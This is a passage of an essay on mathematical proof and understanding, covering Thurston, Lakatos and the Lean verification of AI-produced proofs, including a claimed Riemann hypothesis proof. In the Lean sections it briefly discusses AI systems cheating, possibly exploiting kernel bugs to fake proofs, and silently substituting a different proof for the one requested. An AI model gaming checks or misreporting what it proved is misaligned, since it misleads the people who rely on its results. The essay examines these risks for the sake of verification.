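The Italian school of algebraic geometry is a harder case for Thurston. Between about 1885 and 1935, a group led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi classified algebraic surfaces, which are defined by polynomial equations. Castelnuovo's proofs met the standards of his day. Enriques relied more on geometric insight, and under Severi the school began to announce false results. In 1946, for example, Severi published what he took to be a proof that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface narrows like the tip of a double cone. Such a surface can have 65. Severi did not accept that his arguments were inadequate. The experts closest to the subject had missed the weak points, apparently because they shared the same intuitions.

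De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, found that the leaders of the Italian school of algebraic geometry did not see insight and rigor as opposites. Enriques distinguished small-scale from large-scale rigor, and Severi distinguished formal from substantial rigor. Much of their work turned out to be right, and in the 1950s Kunihiko Kodaira recovered Enriques's classification of surfaces in modern language. André Weil, who helped rebuild the foundations of the subject, defended the pioneers in a passage that Aldo Brigaglia (2001) quotes in *The Creation and Persistence of National Schools*. Weil wrote that when mathematicians are opening up vast new territory, "nothing could be more harmful" than keeping literally to strict standards of rigor.

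The Italian case is strong evidence against letting shared insight replace proofs that outsiders can check. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that understanding is the aim of mathematics, because a false theorem about nodes did not help anyone understand them.

### Why one field emptied and another grew

Thurston drew his most personal evidence from two periods of his career. He first worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the sheets in a stack of paper. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay out, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that good questions remained.

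Looking back, he gave two reasons. First, his papers depended on background that few readers had, and they contained cryptic remarks that most readers never worked out. Second, he had assumed that people wanted answers, when they actually wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed to prove theorems of their own to get credit.

Thurston behaved differently when he turned to three-manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space around every point. His geometrization conjecture says, roughly, that every such space can be cut into pieces, each with one of a few standard geometries. He proved it for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds, and this was the theorem that Jaffe and Quinn complained about. This time he put most of his effort into teaching the background. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers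 typically answered that the notes were beautiful, but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and that the reverse was true of other parts.

Thurston was slow to publish full proofs, which left room for others to find their own. By 1994 the field was thriving and had several proofs of his theorem. He thought mathematicians had needed to learn his ways of thinking more than they needed his proof.

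The critics saw the same history differently. In the 1994 responses, Armand Borel suspected that the lack of complete proofs was harming Thurston's programme. Thurston replied that mathematicians had quickly accepted and used the theorem, and that nobody in the field had asked him for details they could not get. Thurston's comparison of foliations with three-manifolds is not a controlled one, because the work on three-manifolds was connected to the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about recognizing the three-dimensional sphere, which would have attracted people in any case. But people left foliations even though the theorems were correct and in print, so correct answers are evidently not enough to keep people working in a field. Grigori Perelman later proved the full geometrization conjecture with a method based on differential equations, and Thurston had expected that the general proof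 would not extend his own.

### Two proofs of one formula

Most readers cannot judge proofs about three-manifolds, but a formula taught in school raises the same issue. The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2.

The first proof uses induction. For n = 1 the formula gives 1 × 2/2 = 1, which is correct. Now suppose that it is correct for some number k, so that

1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2.

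Adding k + 1 to both sides gives

1 + 2 + … + k + (k + 1) = k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.

This is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. Since the formula is correct for 1, it is also correct for 2, and therefore for 3, and so on for every whole number.

The second proof writes the sum S twice, once forwards and once backwards:

S = 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

S = n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

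Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns. So 2S = n(n + 1), and dividing by 2 gives the formula.

Both arguments prove the formula. The induction only works for someone who already has the formula, whereas the pairing produces it. The pairing also shows that n + 1 is the first number plus the last, and that we divide by 2 because the argument counts every number twice. A reader who has seen this can add up any list of equally spaced numbers. For 5 + 8 + 11 + 14 + 17, the first and last numbers add up to 22, there are five numbers, and the sum is 5 × 22/2 = 55.

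Avigad (2006) noted in *Mathematical Method and Proof* that mathematicians often value a new proof of an old theorem, which would be hard to explain if proofs only had to guarantee that theorems are true. He used three cases from elementary arithmetic to argue that some of their reasons depend on the methods a proof uses, and that the standard models of formal deduction are poorly suited to describing these methods.

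Not everyone would agree that the pairing explains more. Someone who holds the formal view can point out that the dots hide a step, because a formal proof would normally use induction to justify rearranging a sum of n terms. Other readers may find the induction more revealing, because it shows that the formula and the sum both grow by k + 1 at each step. Induction also applies more widely. It proves the formula for the sum of the first n squares, n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, as easily as this one. Pairing fails there because the columns no longer add up to the same number.

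Philosophers have argued about this type of case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice*, explanation has become one of the most widely discussed topics in their field. In 2009 Marc Lange argued that proofs by induction generally do not explain their theorems. One can also prove the formula by checking n = 5 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next number and the previous one. If ordinary induction makes case 1 part of the explanation of case 5, this version makes case 5 part of the explanation of case 1, and explanations should not be circular. A defender of induction can answer that the version starting at 5 is contrived, and need not explain anything just because the ordinary version does.

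Mathematicians agree more about larger theorems, because they can see how later mathematicians used each proof. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then showed that the symmetries among an equation's solutions determine whether it has such a formula. Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Abel's original proof is now essentially forgotten, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

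### How proofs change concepts

A proof can also change what a theorem is about. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), most of which is an imaginary classroom discussion about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Euler's formula for polyhedra is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

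The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. The flat network has one face fewer, so it is enough to show that its V − E + F is 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
3. Take away the triangles one at a time, working from the outside. Each removal takes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total stays the same.
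4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Then a student brings up a solid shaped like a picture frame. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F is 0. One response, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", is to declare that a picture frame is not a real polyhedron. He preferred to ask which step of the proof fails. Step 1 fails, because nobody can stretch the frame flat after removing a face. The class can now turn this hidden assumption into a definition and prove the theorem for all solids that flatten in this way. Mathematicians later used V − E + F to classify surfaces. It is 2 for a surface like a sphere, 0 if there is one hole through it, and −2 if there are two.

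Morris Hirsch told a similar history of the Poincaré conjecture in his response to Jaffe and Quinn. In 1900 Henri Poincaré announced that a certain way of counting the holes in a space is enough to recognize the three-dimensional sphere. In 1904 he found a counterexample and saw that he had neglected the loops one can draw in a space. He then asked whether the loops would be enough, and this question became the conjecture.

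A proof assistant would have rejected step 1 of Cauchy's proof immediately, so formal checking could have exposed the gap sooner. Somebody would still have had to decide whether to exclude the picture frame, restrict the theorem, or start to study solids with holes, and the rules of inference give no reason to prefer one of these options.

### An oracle for every question

Rav took the understanding view to its extreme by imagining an oracle that could tell us whether any mathematical statement is true. He feared that it would ruin mathematics because new ideas are, in words that Weatherall and Wolfson quote, "inextricably bound to the search for and the discovery of proofs". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates this. Attempts to prove it led to methods that number theorists now use on many other problems, which a bare "yes" in 1742 would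 not have given them. According to a review of Rav's 1999 article *Why do we prove theorems?*, he concluded that mathematical knowledge is contained in proofs, and that theorems serve mainly as labels for finding it.

Rav's argument is weakest where it assumes that people would stop looking for proofs once they knew the answers. On the understanding view itself, answers are not what people mainly want. Mathematicians kept looking for better proofs of the four color theorem after a computer had settled it. Klainerman says his most important goal is a shorter, more conceptual proof of his own result on black holes, because the current proof is well over two thousand pages long. The best support for Rav is probably Thurston's experience with foliations, where answers that came quickly and were hard to follow did drive people away. But they left partly because they needed credit for theorems.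 An oracle might therefore end mathematics under the present system of rewards but not under a different one.

An oracle could also help research. In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used an early computer at Cambridge to study equations whose solutions nobody could predict. The results suggested a pattern, which they stated as a conjecture that Boston Review describes as one of the most influential of all time. Someone with an oracle could test every such guess, and drop a false lemma before spending a year trying to prove it. They could even extract a proof by asking whether a formal proof with fewer than a million symbols exists, then whether the first one in alphabetical order begins with a given symbol, and so on, symbol by symbol.

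The proof they obtained might still be unreadable. Benjamin Collas (2026) writes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "an oracle answers; a science explains". He also discusses the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a system of polynomial formulas has an inverse of the same kind. In July 2026, after a counterexample refuted the conjecture, he reports that mathematicians went on to ask what they could learn from the counterexample about the statement. Klainerman expects to use AI proofs in the same way. If he found one interesting, he would look for its essential ideas and try to develop them into methods that apply beyond the original problem, which he says is the part of mathematics he enjoys most.

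## What a machine check of an AI proof establishes

Before looking for ideas in an AI proof, people usually want to know whether the theorem is true. They can often find out using Lean, without anybody having read the proof, but "checked in Lean" can mean several things. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models, and fewer than half came with Lean code. Some people thought every paper with code was definitely correct, while others thought the code showed little, because Lean's kernel had recently turned out to have a bug and AI systems sometimes cheat.

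Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading figure in formalization, thought both groups were wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog he runs, he proposed four questions to ask about such code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

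Programs can do most of the work of compiling the code, comparing theorems and guarding against bugs. A person has to read the statement.

### Reading the statement

Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. Buzzard illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean doesn't require a statement to be true. But nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake.

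A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. They start by defining the distance between two numbers:

```
def distance (a b : ℕ) : ℕ := a - b

theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
  N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ distance p q ≤ 2
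```

In words, above any number N there are two different primes at a distance of at most 2. With the usual meaning of distance, this is the twin prime conjecture, since primes above 2 are odd and two different odd numbers are at least 2 apart. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 11 − 101 is 0, and by this definition the distance from 11 to 101 is 0. To prove the theorem, one can therefore take any prime p above N and any larger prime q, which always exist, as Euclid showed. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, because it is valid for what the code states. If the distance were defined as (a − b) + (b − a), it would be 90 in both directions, the theorem would be the real conjecture, and the easy proof would fail.

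Karazoupis (2026), an independent researcher, did something similar on purpose with Goldbach's conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He replaced the condition that two primes add up to a given even number with one that used this cut-off subtraction, which the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks in an online checking tool accepted the proof, although 6 was the only one of the 999,998 even numbers he tested that equals 3 + 3.

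Someone who knows Lean would probably spot either trick quickly, because the statements are short. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

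He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. This argument does not cover a definition that is too loose, because a list with too much on it makes the theorem easier to prove.

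Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company released its results before some of the formalizations were complete.

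A formal statement can also match a problem's official wording and still miss what people wanted to know. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize Problem about them is whether a flow can "blow up", or become infinitely fast at some point. OpenAI solved this problem in September. The official wording lets an outside force act on the fluid, and OpenAI's solution uses a very contrived one, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not." Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. An AI-assisted proof for the case without a force appeared in November, but the mathematician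 Terence Tao considered it incomplete, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

AI systems can help with this reading by pointing out suspicious definitions. But they have to compare the code with what mathematicians mean, and in the end mathematicians have to say what that is.

### Compiling the code and comparing the theorem

When Lean compiles a project, it processes every file and reports any errors, so large projects need a powerful computer. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. He recalls on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen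 it compile. The company then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

Code that compiles may still fail to prove the theorem. Lean allows authors to write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or to add axioms, and either can make any theorem easy to prove. An author could also redefine a familiar term, so that the theorem looks right but means something else.

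A tool called Comparator tests for these problems. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, the user supplies a challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and a solution file, which contains the real proof. Comparator checks that both files concern exactly the same theorem, down to the definitions, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. A user in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive explains that the challenge file also gives people a short version of the statement to inspect, so they don't have to look for it in the AI's code.

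Running such a tool is safer than relying on what Lean displays. The security firm Trail of Bits found a bug outside Lean's kernel that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as checked, and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel is more serious, because the kernel determines which proofs count as valid. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number always leads to 1. He had produced it with the help of AI, and it contained no `sorry`. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel did not check one part of an unusual kind of definition, and the disproof had an invalid expression in that part. Three days after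 Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to write a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

Mathematicians can guard against such bugs by running a second checker that someone else wrote. The main one, Chris Bailey's nanoda, examined the part that Lean's kernel had skipped. But a week-old version also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that the project had just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. A second checker therefore helps only if it is up to date and designed independently of the first.

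Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wanted a checker with a proof of its own correctness. Claude wrote both the checker, con-leche, and the proof under his close supervision, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption like this unavoidable. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to produce con-ron, a translation into the programming language Rust, which has a different compiler that is unlikely to have the same bug. Since October, the Lean command `lake check --paranoid` has been able to recheck a project with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean.

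Nobody seems to have caught an AI agent using a kernel bug to fake a proof on its own initiative. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try unless someone had explicitly asked it to. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, so it makes sense to guard against this.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians used all of these tests on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in their subject. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. It says that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from the well-understood exceptions called the trivial zeros. If this is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could be. Mathematicians have published thousands of theorems that depend on the hypothesis.

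On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper and that the note covered the mathematics only in fragments. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. It also covered the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions.

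The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" that it was correct and went through Buzzard's questions one by one.

The statement was easier to judge than the proof, because it was already in Mathlib. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes it. In ordinary notation it reads:

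If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The numbers −2(n + 1) are the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The natural numbers in Lean include 0; otherwise the statement would not exclude −2 and would be false. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Excluding 1 ensures that this value doesn't affect the statement.

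The sentence also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ, and there is good evidence that the definition is correct. Loeffler and Stoll, who describe the project behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been very hard with faulty definitions. They also published the statement before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

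The table gives the results of the remaining tests.

| Question | What the checkers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, and volunteers repeated the build in a sandbox cut off from the network | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
| Does it prove the stated theorem? | Volunteers wrote a separate file with Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche, compared it with Alpöge's theorem | An exact match that uses only the three standard axioms |
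| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Volunteers ran nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and Lean's own checker | All accepted the proof |

Most of the checkers worked on an export of the proof, a very long data file that cannot run code and so cannot interfere with them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published this file with a log of his own checks. Nanoda took 28 minutes and con-leche just over three, both on large machines. Anyone who has a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test.

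The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that this run was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the same kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files one at a time. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it. Sutherland recorded this as no verdict rather than a rejection, and the current version of con-leche accepted the proof.

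A sceptic might be more concerned about Claude's part in the checking, since it had also helped to find the proof. Claude wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But Bailey developed nanoda separately, and dozens of other people compiled the code themselves. All of these programs, which have different authors and use different programming languages, would have had to accept a false proof for it to go undetected.

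### When the written proof is a different proof

Alpöge's release left only one argument to check, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in two forms, a written paper and Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the code does not confirm the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

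In OpenAI's case they found two places where the paper and the code differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation N that takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹. Let ‖F‖ₘ stand for the largest value that F and its derivatives up to order m reach. The two versions of the estimate are:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it requires controlling one more derivative of F to get the same result.

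The mismatch arises because the two proofs differ. The paper splits F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Applying N⁻¹ can weaken this bound by one power of 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives weakens it by another m, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. The sum over all pairs is finite because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and a sum with the fourth power, which is also finite. The paper's exponents are correct, so the mismatch gives no reason to think that the written lemma is wrong.

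The other, larger difference concerns a bound on the effect of pressure, which OpenAI uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature. The Lean proof avoids it, splits the integral differently and gets a bound with an additional quantity. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from the one in Lean, and they think there may be more such cases.

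They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that readers should still referee the paper, because people may want to reuse its lemmas and methods. In a report for the news site El-Balad, Reed (2026) quotes Circelli as saying, "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review." When the report appeared on 8 October, it was unclear whether OpenAI would change the code or defend it.

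In its defense, OpenAI could point out that it described its code as containing formalizations of the "results" in the paper, which need not mean every step of every proof. People who formalize by hand also depart from the text, as Commelin did when he replaced a complicated construction in Scholze's proof. But Commelin told Scholze what he had changed, and both learned something from it. If the written proof is wrong, an AI system that revises its code until Lean accepts it will have to find another proof, but it has no need to record what it changed.

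Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They show that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language can be even harder than predicting whether a program will halt. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how often translations go wrong in practice, or whether people would do better. It does suggest that no general test for a faithful translation will be as reliable as the kernel's test for a valid proof.

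A written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's code and fared much worse. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that Vakil had planned to wait another year and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had found problems in the proof with the help of different AI models and written to Vakil about them.

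The truth of the hypothesis doesn't show that Masullo's draft is correct, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. It also makes Lean less useful for judging the draft, because an AI agent that had to produce a Lean version could now use Alpöge's theorem at the first difficult step, and the code would compile. To find out whether Masullo's own ideas work, someone has to follow his argument, and AI models are evidently useful for this as well.

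### What a certificate leaves to trust

A formal proof that passes all four tests settles whether the theorem follows from the axioms. We still have to trust the axioms, the computers and checking programs, and the people who compared the statement with its intended meaning. Running more checkers makes a software error less likely but does not detect a wrong statement, as Karazoupis's use of six checkers showed. The risk of a wrong statement is very small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is one sentence long and experts examined it in advance. The risk is larger for theorems like Axiom's, which come with thousands of lines of definitions that perhaps nobody has read.

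Some mathematicians feel that accepting a theorem because a machine has checked it is not the same as knowing it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes results that people have verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He will not say he knows OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself.

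He is right that most people who rely on a certificate have neither run the checkers nor read their code. But most people who cite the classification of finite simple groups haven't read its proof either, and rely on the experts who have. A certificate is in one way the better authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the whole check in an afternoon, while refereeing a long paper again takes months. For someone like Hales, a check that can be repeated this easily may be most of what is needed. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization."

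Friedman wants to see for himself why a theorem is true, and no checker provides that. In November, nobody could do that for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge wrote in his note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he too depended on Lean to know that his proof was correct.

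## Whether a correct proof that nobody understands is enough

Alpöge's proof is an extreme case of a problem that goes back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem with a computer. Nobody could check every step of their proof by hand, but experts could follow its strategy. In November 2026 nobody could follow even the strategy of the Riemann proof. Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Almost everyone agrees that this is a pity, but mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether it is a defect in the proof.

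### From four colors to Kepler

The four color theorem is the result that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. To prove it, we suppose that some map needs a fifth color, and pick such a map with as few regions as possible. Four colors are then enough for every map with fewer regions. If the chosen map contained a region with only three neighbors, we could shrink that region until it disappeared, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the region back. Its neighbors would use at most three colors, leaving one free for it, so the map would not need a fifth color. A smallest counterexample therefore cannot contain such a region.

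Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out. Every map contains a region with at most five neighbors, so it would be enough to show that all such regions are reducible. Alfred Kempe published a proof of this in 1879, but eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbors. Appel and Haken drew up a list of larger arrangements and showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. Their computer then verified that each one is reducible. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, report that the list had 1,834 arrangements and that checking them took more than a month of computing time.

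Sceptics could doubt both the computer program and the long part that Appel and Haken had worked out by hand, which contained some small mistakes. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, removed both doubts with a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. He started from a simpler version of the argument, published in 1997, which has 633 arrangements. His proof covers the reasoning as well as the computation, so nobody has to trust a separate program. But the only explanation of why four colors are enough is still that hundreds of cases have been checked. Duede and Davey noted that, as of 2024, nobody had produced a proof that people could check without a computer.

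Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had a similar history. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, the twelve referees faced 339 pages and around 3 gigabytes of computer files. The later formal proof has about half a million lines of code, which the proof assistant expands into hundreds of millions of elementary steps, as Yu and Jia (2025) report in *Truth Without Comprehension*. Someone who read a thousand steps an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to read each hundred million. Nobody has to do this to learn how the proof works, because Hales had explained it in print. Appel and Haken had also published an argument for why checking the list is enough, but in the Riemann hypothesis case there was only the code.

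### Can people learn a theorem from a machine?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can check every step, so accepting the four color theorem would change what they meant by a proof. By Duede and Davey's account, he thought that our knowledge of the theorem also depends on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably produce true results. People can learn this only from experience, as they learn that a thermometer is reliable. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become an empirical subject, in which running a program is a kind of experiment.

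Another philosopher, Tyler Burge, disagreed in 1998, and his argument starts from human memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may remember that she has already proved some lemma. She relies on that earlier reasoning without first testing her memory, and her paper does not include the premise that her memory is good. Burge held that people may trust their memory unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that Appel and Haken could trust their computer on the same terms. The program did what they would have done by hand, only faster, and they knew exactly how it treated each case.

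Burge contrasted the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record gives other people a reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey do not count that belief as mathematical knowledge, and they say the same about beliefs based on an AI system's track record. Suppose someone trains a neural network to recognize graphs that can be colored with four colors, and it has never made a mistake. Its output for a new list of graphs would still not give mathematical knowledge, because nobody could say what procedure it had followed. Adding a transparent proof checker solves the problem, because the checker does what a patient human checker would do. People can then learn a theorem from the checker's output, even if the proof came from an opaque machine and is too complex for a person to check.

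If Duede and Davey are right, mathematicians have known since November that the Riemann hypothesis is true, in the same way they know other theorems. Claude is in the position of the genius, but the checkers are programs whose rules people understand. This answers Tymoczko's worry, at least for anyone who accepts Burge's comparison with memory. But it concerns only how people know *that* a theorem is true, so someone could accept it and still complain that they learned nothing else from the proof.

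### What a correct proof can lack

Weatherall and Wolfson turn this complaint into a general argument. They use "epistemic value" to mean whatever makes a proof useful for the purposes mathematicians have in proving things. They argue that being formalizable is not enough to give a proof epistemic value, because a correct proof can establish something nobody wants to know. The theorem may be trivial, or it may concern structures unconnected to the rest of mathematics.

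Weatherall and Wolfson expect an objection modeled on an old joke proof that every whole number is interesting. If some numbers were uninteresting, one of them would be the smallest, and that would make it interesting. By similar reasoning, every proof would be interesting because some feature sets it apart. They reply that the value of a proof depends on what mathematicians are trying to do, and mathematicians are not trying to list the sentences that some formal system allows.

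In their view, a proof of an interesting theorem can also fall short if it doesn't show why the theorem is true. The proof should derive the theorem from results readers already understand, using techniques they accept. Proofs that no human mathematician can understand "do not contribute to the activity mathematicians are engaged in".

The Riemann proof suggests that this last claim is too strong. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves grant that merely knowing a theorem can be valuable because it helps people prove other things. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number n is prime. The test combines n with a second number, called the base. A prime passes with every base, and a composite number fails with some. Miller's work, which Eric Bach later sharpened, shows that a composite n must fail with some base up to 2(ln n)² if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet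 L-functions. For a 100-digit number, the test then needs at most about 106,000 bases.

Alpöge's proof covers these L-functions, so the test no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis, and if n passes, it is proved prime. Other methods could already prove this, but many of the theorems that assumed the hypothesis also became unconditional. None of this requires anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. Weatherall and Wolfson could answer that the value comes from Miller's and Bach's work, which people understand. But that work relied for decades on an unproved premise, which was finally proved in 17 million lines of unread code.

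### Mistakes that helped mathematics

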